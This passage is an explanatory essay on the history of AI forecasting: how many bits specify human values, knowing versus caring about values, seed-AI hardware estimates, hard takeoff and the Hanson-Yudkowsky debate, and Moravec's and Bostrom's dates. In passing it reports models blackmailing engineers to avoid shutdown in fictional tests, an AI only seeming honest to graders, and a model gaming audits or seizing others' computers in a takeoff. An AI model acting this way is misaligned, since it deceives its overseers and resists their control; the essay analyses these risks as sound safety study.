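Griffiths's interface, Yudkowsky's pointer and Mahoney's one-line definition all rely on the last term being small. Similarly, the genome can be short only because a cell is there to read it.

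A real document now gives some idea of how large the last term might be. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to behave and why. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new constitution*, gives its length as over 35,000 tokens. At 4.5 characters per token and about one bit per character:

35,000 × 4.5 × 1 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁵ bits

The table compares this with the older figures and shows how long one person would take to dictate each at 7 bits per second without a break.

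| What is counted | Bits | Time to dictate |
|---|---|---|
| The definition Griffiths hoped for | 10⁵ | 4 hours |
| Claude's constitution | 1.6 × 10⁵ | 6 hours |
| What one person remembers (Landauer) | 10⁹ | 4.5 years |
| What Kimi K2 can hold | 4 × 10¹² | 18,000 years |
| Mahoney's definition of friendliness | 10¹⁷ | 450 million years |

Griffiths's figure was within a factor of two of the size of Anthropic's constitution, while Mahoney's was about 600 billion times too high for a document of this kind. Griffiths was partly lucky. He chose his number because people could cope with it, and Anthropic presumably kept its constitution to a length that people could write and discuss for much the same reason.

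The constitution can be short only because its reader already understands English and knows about human life. If Claude can hold as much as Kimi K2, its parameters have room for 25 million times as many bits as the constitution contains, which is still only 1/25,000 of 10¹⁷ bits. The constitution is not the whole specification, because Anthropic also trains Claude on many other examples. Nobody has shown that an AI that followed the constitution perfectly would be friendly in Yudkowsky's sense, and Anthropic describes it as a step that it hopes is in the right direction.

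It can also be hard to train a model to have the right goal, even when specifying that goal takes few bits. If a model could adopt any of a billion goals, choosing one would take only about 30 bits, but a training example supplies some of those bits only if the goals would lead to different answers on it. An honest AI and one that only seems honest to its graders will give the same answers whenever the graders can check, so the developer can't tell from even a million such examples which one it has built.

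Human behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way. When Fred asks for box A, he may want a diamond and be mistaken about where it is, or he may want an empty box. An observer can't tell which without an assumption about how people make mistakes. Arbital described this problem for an AI that learns values from labelled examples, where the result could be very bad if the examples left even 50 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition ambiguous.

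### Knowing values and acting on them

Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had stressed how hard it would be to write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that language models had given people a usable description of human values earlier and more easily than the Institute's writings had suggested. He said GPT-4 could already judge ordinary moral situations about as well as most people, and developers could use its judgements. He did not claim the Institute had predicted that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values.

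Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to know what people value, and that the hard part was making it care about those values.

The older texts give some support to both sides. In 2004 Yudkowsky already considered it easier to choose a good goal than to design an AI that would hold such a goal without wiping out humanity. He illustrated the harder problem with an AI that is trained to make people smile and fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. That AI might know that nobody wanted this.

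But Arbital also compared specifying "worthwhile happiness" to writing a rule by hand that recognises pictures of cats, which it considered impossible. Programs learned from examples to recognise cats, and language models learned from text to discuss happiness. Arbital had mentioned learning as an alternative to writing rules by hand, but warned that it might be hard. Barnett was right that learning to describe human values turned out to be a much smaller obstacle than it had looked.

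Arbital also warned that people should be suspicious of an AI that gave correct moral answers "from nowhere", because it had probably learned to say whatever made its programmers trust it. A language model gets its moral knowledge from training text, which is full of moral judgements. But it can also learn from that text what a trustworthy assistant would say, so people still have reason to be suspicious of its motives.

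The arithmetic did show that nobody could write out a complete description of what everyone wants. Even one person's memory would take years to dictate, so a workable plan has to let the AI learn about people from people. This conclusion would hold even if Mahoney's figure were wrong by a factor of a million. But no bit count could show whether an AI would act on a definition once it had one. Late in 2025, according to Willison, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite an early version of its constitution, which Anthropic had used to train it. The length of that text doesn't show whether the model follows it or can only repeat it.

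### What training has changed

Anthropic's experiments give some direct evidence about how a model comes to act on values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier finding that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried different kinds of training on older Claude models to see which would prevent such behavior.

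Training a model on cases much like the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better. The model's own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though the dilemmas in those examples were always someone else's. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Good behaviour can therefore carry over to situations quite unlike those in training. How far it carries over depends on what the examples teach, so a developer could not predict it from the size of the training set.

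The poor audit results also support Mahoney's doubts about Griffiths's tests. A developer who trained on cases like the test and then relied on the score would have overestimated the model's improvement. Separate audits showed the difference here, but auditors of a more capable model would have to allow for the possibility that it was trying to pass the audit.

Arbital had predicted from the complexity of value that good behaviour might not carry over to new situations. It argued that skill at answering factual questions has a simple core, so an AI that learns it on some problems will do well on very different ones. Values, it argued, have no such core, so an AI that behaves well on familiar problems may still fail on a new one. The training on cases like the test fits this prediction, since it raised the test score without improving the audits. The advice training counts against a strict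 version of the prediction, because its benefits did carry over, at least in older models and in the situations Kutasov and colleagues tested.

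## How little hardware a self-improving AI would need

In 2000 Yudkowsky expected a small private team to build the first seed AI. Whether it could do so depended partly on how much hardware it needed. If a few thousand dollars' worth of computers was enough, a handful of programmers could build one without anyone noticing, and a careless group could do it as cheaply as a careful one. If it took one of the world's largest supercomputers, a government could list the possible builders and monitor them.

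In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky made the project responsible for ensuring that computers able to run the seed AI existed and that the project could use them. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he connected hardware with safety through the idea of a "hard takeoff", a jump from human level or below to superintelligence within days or hours. He thought that when this becomes possible depends only on how much computing power an AI has and how well it can rewrite its own code. Neither depends on how much the programmers have taught the AI about friendliness, so a hard takeoff could happen before they were ready.

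Yudkowsky thought that Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk by switching on Eurisko, because nobody knew at the time that such a program could not begin runaway self-improvement on such a weak computer. Physicists had calculated before the first atomic test whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but as far as he knew, nobody had considered Eurisko a risk.

He suggested an easy safeguard for similar programs. A program that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day should alert the programmers and shut down if it makes 50,000. It should check the count after every improvement, because a machine with 2 GHz parts might improve itself a great deal in an hour.

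### From a hundred brains to a tenth of one

Yudkowsky's first estimate of the hardware spanned three orders of magnitude. It appeared in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), where he was replying to the philosopher Max More, who was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would immediately lead to something drastically more intelligent.

Yudkowsky described self-improvement in terms of power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing available, and efficiency is how much intelligence a program gets out of it. A more intelligent program can improve its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again. He did not write this as a sum, but it is easy to do so. Suppose that each gain in intelligence leads to another gain k times as large. If k is less than 1, a first gain of 1 adds up to:

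1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

At k = 0.5 the total gain is 2, and at k = 0.9 it is 10. In both cases the AI eventually stalls, or "bottlenecks". If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit until something else changes. Yudkowsky called the start of this stage the "Transcend Point".

He admitted that an AI might well stall at the human level. All people have roughly the same intelligence, which could point to a bottleneck that limits every mind. He answered that people can't rewire their own brains, so human intelligence has never been able to improve itself this way.

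The computing power the process needs depends on the programmers' skill. Nobody knew how the brain wires itself, so a clumsy imitation might take a hundred times the brain's power and still be "crude and almost unconscious". It might use a tenth of the Internet of 2018 and run very slowly. But if programmers could write more efficient code than evolution had, an AI might reach human-level ability with a tenth of the brain's power and run on the Internet of 1998, or on a single supercomputer in 2018.

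The clumsy AI would improve more suddenly. Once it became as efficient as a brain, it would need only 1 percent of its hardware to match its old intelligence, and it could use the other 99 percent to become smarter. The efficient AI would have no spare hardware, so it might stay at the human level for years, until computers had doubled in power two or three times, though Yudkowsky thought it would stay there for ten years at most. People would therefore get more warning from an AI cheap enough for a small team to build than from an expensive one, unless the cheap one could take over other people's computers.

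The figures 100 and 1/10 were both guesses about how programmers compare with evolution, and Yudkowsky called the whole essay a series of educated guesses.

### Thirty-two processors

Three years later, Hixson (2001) gave a much more specific number. In *The Dazzle Effect*, a mailing-list message of 16 August, he recalled reading, he thought in *Creating Friendly AI*, that a seed AI would need at least 32 processors running at 2 GHz (two billion cycles a second). He then worked out what that hardware would cost.

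A company had announced a 2 GHz chip the day before. Hixson had heard that a fairly cheap board let one PC use eight processors, and that new cables would soon carry 3.2 billion bits a second over 100 metres. He expected about $10,000 to buy roughly twice the minimum computing power by the end of the year, and a tidier version, with 64 separate machines in a rack, to cost less than $20,000 early the next year. He thought any reasonably profitable business could then afford the hardware, but that software was still "the sticky point".

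Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had pulled the number "out of thin air" as an example. He had chosen it so that a team could buy the machines immediately rather than in five years, and it was for an AI still in development, not a finished seed AI. He thought that if human-level intelligence needed so little hardware, somebody would probably have built it already, however difficult the software was.

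Yudkowsky did not entirely disown the number, though. In the same message he called it a "minimum strength for development", which is close to how Hixson had read it. He went further than Hixson, saying that any profitable business could already buy enough hardware to start, if it knew what it was doing, and that this had probably been true in 1995. A desktop computer of 1995 carried out about 10⁸ instructions a second, so the combined speed of a hundred of them was about a ten-thousandth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Yudkowsky gave no calculation to show that this was enough.

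He thought people who did not know what they were doing would need much more hardware, probably substantially more than the human mind has. As an extreme case, he imagined a Moon made of "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. With that much power, he doubted it would take him a week to produce a mind, because he could simply let programs evolve.

*Creating Friendly AI* makes the general form of this argument. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knows how much computing power it takes to build an AI, because the answer depends on how clever the researchers are. He argued that less clever researchers can succeed as computers improve, and that somebody might create an AI by accident with a single machine a thousand times as powerful as a brain, or a network a million times as powerful.

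More computing power does not make it easier to work out how to make an AI friendly, so he expected the danger to grow each year. He thought a careful project could keep up with its rivals as long as hardware was scarce, because friendliness should take less than a tenth of the programming. With abundant hardware, a rival could let programs evolve quickly, and the extra work on friendliness would hold the careful project back. He wrote that humanity might survive a race between ten leading projects under those conditions, but not one between a hundred.

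The argument about skill does not depend on the 32 processors, but it makes any estimate of the minimum hardware nearly impossible to check. If a team with enough hardware fails, one can always say the team lacked the insight.

### Fast parts and slow minds

Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve quickly partly because computer parts are so much faster than brain cells. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while Hixson's processors ran at two billion cycles a second:

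2 × 10⁹ / 200 = 10⁷

If thought sped up by the same factor, a machine would do more than 1,100 years of human thinking in an hour. In 2008 Yudkowsky made the related point that a 2 GHz processor can carry out about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week.

The argument's weak step is inferring fast thought from fast parts. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses working at the same time, while a simple processor handles one operation at a time. Even with parts ten million times faster than the brain's, the processor would need 50,000 seconds to work through all the synapses once, at one operation per synapse. The brain does this in 1/200 of a second, so the simulation would run ten million times slower than the brain. With 32 processors, it would still be about 300,000 times slower.

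Billy Brown had raised this problem on a mailing list in April 2000. Another member had asked why an intelligent program could not run very slowly on the computers of the day. Brown answered that it could if it had enough storage, but asked what good a human-level AI would be if it ran a million times slower than a person.

Yudkowsky replied that even a slow AI would do "a great deal of good". It could rewrite its own code, however slowly, or leave most of its work to fast automatic processes and think consciously only now and then. It would run faster on next year's hardware, and it might persuade IBM to pay for more of this year's. Its makers would know that they had solved the problem of intelligence. They could also give a version on CD to Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, to run on the first computer built with nanotechnology.

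At a millionth of human speed, an AI would do about 32 seconds' worth of human thinking in a year. It would need more than 900 years to do the programming a person does in an eight-hour day, so it could not get far by rewriting itself. Even a ten-second answer to a visitor from IBM would take nearly four months. Yudkowsky's suggestion to leave most of the work to automatic processes is better, because ordinary programs already do many things far faster than people. His strongest point was that the design would still be valuable, because anyone who owned a bigger computer could run it at a useful speed.

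Faster parts help when enough of them work in parallel. Only about 100 neurons can fire one after another in half a second, so quick thoughts can't take many successive steps. A machine with enough processors might carry out those steps much faster, but the processors have to exchange results. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a measure, suggested by Sandberg, that compares the time a signal takes to cross a mind with the time its parts take for one step. A nerve signal crosses the brain in about a thousandth of a second, well within the time a neuron takes for one step. Light travels only 15 centimetres in one cycle of a 2 GHz processor, so the processors in a cluster that fills a room spend many cycles waiting for signals.

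Much of the speed advantage can disappear in practice, as it does with Kimi K2. The model passes each token through 61 layers in turn, so at 50 tokens a second it completes about 3,000 layers a second. Each layer takes some 600,000 cycles of a chip running at nearly 2 GHz, because fetching parameters and exchanging results between chips is slow. Some companies run large models on special chips at more than 1,000 tokens a second, or about 300 times the speed of speech, which is still more than four orders of magnitude short of a ten-million-fold advantage.

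### Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeoff

Late in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether a small project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" stands for the sound of an AI taking off. Hanson agreed that machines would eventually change everything, perhaps quickly, but he doubted that one machine in a basement could do it alone.

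He made the point with a rough multiplication. Imagine that a project finds twenty deep insights, each of which makes its AI twice as effective, just enough to find the next one:

2²⁰ ≈ 10⁶

Hanson thought even a millionfold improvement would be far too small for a tiny project to overtake the world. The project would need many more insights, or much more powerful ones. He had worked in AI and had seen no such insights, only endless variations on a few old ideas. He thought AI systems mainly lacked knowledge, which takes a long time to collect and which projects benefit from sharing.

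He also looked for earlier cases of self-improvement. In the 1960s the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the mouse and much else, but it did not get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the feedback loop was too weak, because better tools did not change the engineers' brains. In the sum above, Engelbart's k was well below 1.

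Hanson's other evidence was economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 1,000 years after it, and every 15 years with industry. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But no single farm or factory had taken over the world in the earlier jumps, since other people copied the new methods. Yudkowsky thought one could learn little from such averages about a mind that can redesign itself. He pointed out that human brains are only a few times as large as those of chimpanzees and have much the same design, yet only humans went to the Moon.

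Neither of them had a way to measure k. Two past jumps are very few to generalise from. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a modest change in a brain can have huge effects, but not that an AI could find a series of such changes in a week.

### Cheap to run and expensive to train

At one operation per cycle, Hixson's 32 processors, running at 2 GHz, would carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. Kimi K2, a modern language model, needs that many to produce one token, so the cluster would have been fast enough to write about 45 words a minute, the speed of a typical typist. But it would not have had enough memory. The model takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and an ordinary PC of 2001 could use at most 4 gigabytes, so 32 of them could hold about an eighth of it.

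DeepSeek's small distilled model, which beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics, would fit easily. It has 1.5 billion parameters and needs about 3 × 10⁹ operations per token, so the cluster could in principle produce some 20 tokens a second. A hard problem that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about eight minutes. Yudkowsky's invented number was reasonable in the narrow sense that the machines of 2001 could have run a program that reasons well about mathematics, if somebody had been able to supply its parameters.

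Training is a different matter:

3 × 10²⁴ FLOP / 6.4 × 10¹⁰ per second ≈ 4.7 × 10¹³ seconds ≈ 1.5 million years

Training Kimi K2 in four months would have taken about 150 million of Hixson's processors. At $10,000 for 64, they would have cost more than $20 billion, and at 100 watts each, they would have drawn 15 gigawatts, the output of about fifteen large nuclear reactors.

The table puts the estimates on one scale, using Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second for the brain.

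| Hardware | Operations per second | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 32 processors at 2 GHz (2001) | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | developing a seed AI |
| Kimi K2 at 50 tokens a second | 3 × 10¹² | running the finished model |
| A tenth of a brain (Yudkowsky, 1998) | 10¹³ | running a human-level AI |
| A hundred brains (Yudkowsky, 1998) | 10¹⁶ | creating a crude seed AI |
| Kimi K2's training computers | 3 × 10¹⁷ | training over four months |

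Yudkowsky's guess of a hundred brains is the closest to what training took, though it is still 30 times too low on this scale. It would be 30 times too high if the brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, the upper estimate in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*. His remark that people who don't understand intelligence need more hardware than a mind has also holds up well. Developers of language models use large amounts of computing, in a few very large data centres, to find a program that nobody knows how to write.

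Those data centres also have something like the spare capacity that worried him in 1998. The computers that trained Kimi K2 could run about 100,000 copies of it at 50 tokens a second. A developer that trained an AI able to do research could likewise run many copies of it on hardware the company already owned, as soon as training ended. The danger here comes from the amount of that hardware rather than from how little an AI needs.

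The hardware needed for any fixed ability keeps shrinking, though. OpenAI found that the computation needed to train a program to a fixed standard of image recognition fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 per year. For language models, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, twenty halvings take a little over 13 years. The field has therefore been finding improvements like Hanson's twenty insights, but this has taken years and the work of thousands of people.

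This limits how long the cost of training can protect anyone. If an ability at first requires the largest data centres, and the trend continues, a group with a thousandth of their computing power could train an equally capable model less than seven years later. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The size of k depends partly on how much AI can speed up AI research. Handing part of the work to AI may gain little, because people still have to do the rest. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by:

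1 / (1 − f)

If AI makes 12 percent of a project's code changes alone and people have to help with the other 88 percent, the project speeds up by a factor of only about 1.14. The real figure could be higher, because people would probably also work faster on the changes they share with AI. It could also be lower, because research involves much besides code, including waiting for experiments to finish.

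The speed-up grows much faster once AI does most of the work. Raising AI's share of the work, f, from 50 to 60 percent increases the speed-up from 2 to 2.5 times, while raising it from 90 to 99 percent increases the speed-up from 10 to 100 times. Even a 100-fold speed-up would not guarantee the kind of chain reaction Yudkowsky described, because each further improvement might be harder to find than the last.

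There has at least been more warning than in the basement story. In September, OpenAI described how AI was accelerating its research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that this acceleration was creating new dangers. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### The case for a gaming PC

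A different design might still need very little hardware. In January 2023, Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed that researchers had known how to build such an AI for about three years and had spent that time making it efficient.

The card can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to Byrnes's upper bound of 10¹⁴ for the brain. He first estimated that an adult's knowledge takes up no more than about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read in full 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised that limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man said to have memorised 9,000 books. The card's memory holds less than that, but he kept his original odds.

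In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky made the bolder claim that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence onto a 286, a chip from 1982. He thought human programmers might eventually get it onto a home computer from 1995, though perhaps only after centuries of work. Byrnes doubted the claim about the 286. He thought its maximum of 16 megabytes of memory was too little to hold what a person knows, and that the chip was too slow to work out the missing knowledge whenever it was needed. But he saw no practical reason to settle the matter, because if a gaming PC is enough to run such an AI, the hardware is already too widespread to control. People had bought about 130,000 of these graphics cards by the time he wrote.

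One objection is that the first human-level AI will be so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's largest cluster. Byrnes answered that far more people experiment on small clusters than on large ones, so a start-up or a university group might find a better method first. His main worry about his estimate was that researchers might miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with more computing power. Language models may be an example. Their success shows that an approach using a lot of computing power works, but it doesn't rule out one that needs less.

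If a different design also learned as efficiently as a person, training would be cheap too. Byrnes's comparison of growing up with a year's work implies that training would take about 20 years on one card, or one year on 20 cards:

20 × 8.3 × 10¹³ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

That is a sixtieth of what Kimi K2 took. At their original price of about $1,600 each, twenty cards would cost $32,000, not much more than Hixson's rack of 64 machines. Nobody has shown that such a design exists outside the brain, and the calculation leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth.

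Byrnes doubted that the computing power needed for training would matter much for controlling AI in the long run. Even if only a few closely watched companies could train a human-level AI, he expected its parameters to leak eventually, and other people could then adapt it with far less computing power. Moonshot itself published Kimi K2's parameters, so a group can modify the model without repeating the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training.

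## From hardware estimates to dates

Anyone with an estimate of the brain's speed could turn it into a year. If computers get faster at a steady rate, the wait depends only on how many doublings separate the fastest machine from the brain:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(speed needed / speed available)

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Moravec's figure for the brain, 10¹⁴, is about 67 times as high, or six doublings. Bostrom took Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips, to mean a doubling every 12 to 18 months. Six doublings take six to nine years, and he predicted that supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008. His own upper figure of 10¹⁷ needs sixteen doublings. He predicted that supercomputers would reach it between 2015 and 2024, a year or two later than the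 same calculation gives. He expected leading AI laboratories to have comparable machines within another ten years, and superintelligence to arrive in the first third of the century.

Such dates are not very sensitive to errors in the hardware estimate, because they depend on its logarithm. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's speed moves the date by five years. In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that even a thousandfold error would shift the date by only 20 years, which implies a doubling every two years.

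An error in the doubling time matters more, because it multiplies the whole wait. A different doubling time accounts for the nine years between Bostrom's dates of 2015 and 2024. He also thought Moore's law had little predictive power more than about fifteen years ahead, so both dates lay beyond the point where he trusted the trend.

### Moravec's moving date

Moravec's dates changed for reasons that had little to do with the brain. He recalled noticing in 1974 that the price of a transistor was falling a hundredfold every decade, or by half every 18 months. Intel had begun to sell a computer on a single chip, and a million of those might supply the 10¹² operations a second he then thought the brain performed. He guessed that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars.

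By the end of the 1970s no such programme had appeared. Moravec now thought it would take about 20 years, if people worked as hard on AI as they did in the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he had given up on an AI supercomputer too, and started asking when an ordinary researcher could afford the hardware. The date moved from the 1980s to the 2020s mainly because he kept assuming a smaller budget.

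In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach the same speed by 2030. The two dates are easy to confuse. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an essay written as imaginary conversations, has Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010. Several readers objected in the comments, quoting passages in which Moravec expected machines to match people about 40 years after 1988, once the hardware was cheap.

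Moravec had good reason to care about price. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS for some 35 years, until around 1990, while their price fell from a million dollars to tens of thousands. The fastest machines improved enormously over the same period, so a graph of supercomputer speeds would have been a poor guide to what AI researchers could use.

In the 1990s Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, to 10¹⁴ operations per second, which by itself would have delayed his predicted date by about five years. But computing had also been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed, so he still predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by about 2030.

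### The hardware mostly came on time

Readers can check these dates against the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. It ranks machines by how many FLOP per second they achieve when solving a standard set of equations. For cheap machines, the best comparison is a graphics card for computer games, though its price leaves out the rest of the computer.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Expected | What happened |
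|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s: supercomputer, with a weapons-lab effort | 10¹² | late 1990s | 1997, at a US weapons laboratory |
| Moravec, 1988: $10 million supercomputer | 10¹³ | before 2010 | by 2004, for about $6 million |
| Bostrom, 1998: fastest supercomputer | 10¹⁴ | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998: fastest supercomputer | 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Moravec, 1988: $1,000 computer | 10¹³ | by 2030 | 2017, with a $700 graphics card |
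| Moravec, 1990s: $1,000 computer | 10¹⁴ | about 2030 | almost in 2022, with a $1,600 graphics card |
| Kurzweil, 2001: $1,000 computer | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 | too slow by a factor of about 240 |

These results are very good for forecasts made up to 40 years ahead. The card in the sixth row is the RTX 4090, which runs at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In 2022, $1,600 bought about as much as $900 did in 1998.

Yudkowsky adds a footnote saying that Moravec "just about nailed" the supercomputer and that the actual year was 2008. That year is too late, because Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10¹³ in 2002. By 2004, according to Moravec, Virginia Tech had reached the same speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers, for less than the $10 million he had allowed. In 2008 the fastest machine passed 10¹⁵, a hundred times Moravec's figure. The correction makes Moravec a better forecaster of hardware, and it lengthens the time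 that the hardware existed without the AI.

Kurzweil's forecast missed because he expected growth in computing power to speed up. He predicted that a $1,000 computer in 2049 would be ten billion times as powerful as the one he expected in 2023, which would require a doubling about every nine months. Graphics cards can do simpler arithmetic several times faster, which narrows the gap in the table but doesn't close it. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a 240-fold increase takes about 12 years.

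Nobody had a human-level AI to run on the 2005 machine, and it was too slow to train a model like Kimi K2. At 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that model's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training would have taken almost 700 years. The supercomputer that passed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2018 could have done it in about nine months, if somebody had known how and had collected the text. A single machine therefore became fast enough to train a strong language model at roughly Bostrom's upper figure, but this is a coincidence, because he had estimated the speed needed to run a copy of a brain.

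### When a computer costs less than an engineer

Some members of the mailing lists preferred to compare prices. In *RE: Whats in store for 2008?* (2001), nde_plume pointed out that people in the 1950s could have built a machine as fast as the brain, given enough money. The writer thought the date that mattered was when a computer would do an engineer's work for less than the engineer's pay.

The writer began with Moravec's 10¹⁴ and reduced it. Engineers work about 20 percent of the hours in a week and spend half of that time communicating. Perhaps a tenth of the brain is for conscious thought. Two further factors of a half allowed for people's inability to work on several things at once and for a brain that evolved for "picking berries, and spearing rabbits":

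10¹⁴ × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s

An engineer paid $80,000 a year supplied about 10¹⁴ operations per dollar. A $500 computer running at 10⁹ FLOP/s for three years supplied 1.8 × 10¹⁴ per dollar. By this reckoning, computers had already become cheaper than engineers in 2001. The writer concluded only that cheap hardware was a precondition, that the software lagged far behind, and that guessing when it would be ready was "a crap shoot".

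The same message questioned a popular argument about what would follow. If AIs take over chip design, the argument went, each doubling of speed could take half as long as the last:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Computing power would then become infinite after four years. But somebody still has to refit the factory for each new chip, and once the design takes less than a day, the time between chips depends mostly on the factory.

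Two years later Dani Eder used a similar comparison to get a date for the Singularity. His sum survives in a reply to it, *RE: Dating TEOTWAWKI* (2003), whose title stands for "the end of the world as we know it". Eder assumed that a computer doing a design engineer's work around the clock would be worth about $3 million, and that it would need between 100 and 100,000 teraflops (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s) to match a brain:

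$3 million / 100 teraflops = $30,000 per teraflop

$3 million / 100,000 teraflops = $30 per teraflop

He expected prices to reach these thresholds in 5 to 20 years, and added seven years for people to put the computers to good use, which gave a range of 2015 to 2030. The arithmetic is consistent, since a thousandfold fall in price over 15 years means a halving every 18 months. The $3 million figure is also plausible. At $80,000 a year for a 40-hour week, a machine that works all 168 hours would do $336,000 worth of work a year, enough to cover its price in about nine years.

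Michael LaTorra, who wrote the reply, liked the economic approach but thought the inputs too uncertain to narrow down the date. He also suspected that people would learn to use the new machines much faster than they had learned to use personal computers.

Eder's price forecast held up. In 2022 the RTX 4090 cost about $19 per teraflop, already below his lower threshold. Adding his seven years gives 2029. His method has an advantage over Moravec's and Bostrom's because it accounts for when people would have a reason to use the machines. But the seven years cover only deployment, so his estimate works only if someone has discovered how to write the program by the time the hardware is cheap.

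### A deadline set by nanotechnology

The most ambitious dates of the period were targets. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky set 2010 as the deadline for a seed AI, and preferred 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He announced the plan on 1 January in a message, *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which gave 2010 as the target, provided that work started soon.

Yudkowsky derived the target by comparing what he called CRNS ("current rate, no Singularity") dates, the years in which technologies would arrive if work on them continued at its present pace and no other breakthrough interfered. He put AI at 2020 and the uploading of human minds into computers at 2040. For nanotechnology, he started with Drexler's 1995 forecast of 2015 and adjusted it for later progress to a median of 2012. Recent breakthroughs and investments then persuaded him that 2010 or earlier was more likely.

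AI therefore had to arrive at least ten years ahead of its natural date. Yudkowsky thought it could, because AI was comparatively easy to invest in and speed up, whereas nobody could bring uploading forward by 30 years. The calculation is a sound way to choose a goal, but it can't be used to judge whether anyone can reach it. The result also depended heavily on the forecast for nanotechnology, which turned out to be far too early.

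Hardware did influence his expected date. In January 2001 another list member noticed that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he explained that he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, that nanotechnology had advanced faster than he expected, and that he had cut his estimate of the necessary computing power by three or four orders of magnitude.

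Yudkowsky cut his hardware estimate by three or four orders of magnitude because brain cells are slow. Running a spreadsheet on 200-hertz chips would take a huge number of them working in parallel, and he thought the brain similarly used most of its computing power to make up for its slow parts. He had earlier expected human-equivalent hardware, at 10¹⁷ operations a second, in 2025. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it takes 15 to 20 years to grow by three or four orders of magnitude, so the cut would bring that date forward to between 2005 and 2010. He did not publish this calculation, but his new date of 2008 is near the middle of that range.

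Samantha Atkins asked him where she could read the argument about slow brain cells and what evidence supported it. He answered that he was not making a career of it and only had to choose the best argument he could find. So fifteen to twenty years of his forecast could have depended on an untested idea.

### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, Moravec's old adviser, thought nobody could put a date on human-level AI. In *The Singularity* (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002), a pair of replies to Kurzweil, he agreed that it would come and would transform society. But he thought it required fundamental new ideas, and nobody could predict when someone would have them. It might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take 500. He complained that Kurzweil was leading the cheers without working on the problem, and counted Moravec and Drexler as cheerleaders too.

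McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, still held that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough for AI. If he was right, the crossover had happened in the 1970s, and its date could not help predict when AI would arrive. When a program needed a great deal of computing to match a person, he concluded that its designers did not understand the task.

McCarthy had once estimated the missing ideas himself, half in jest. *The Plan to Singularity* quotes his estimate as 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. The list has the form of a Fermi estimate, but no one can chart the supply of such scientists over time.

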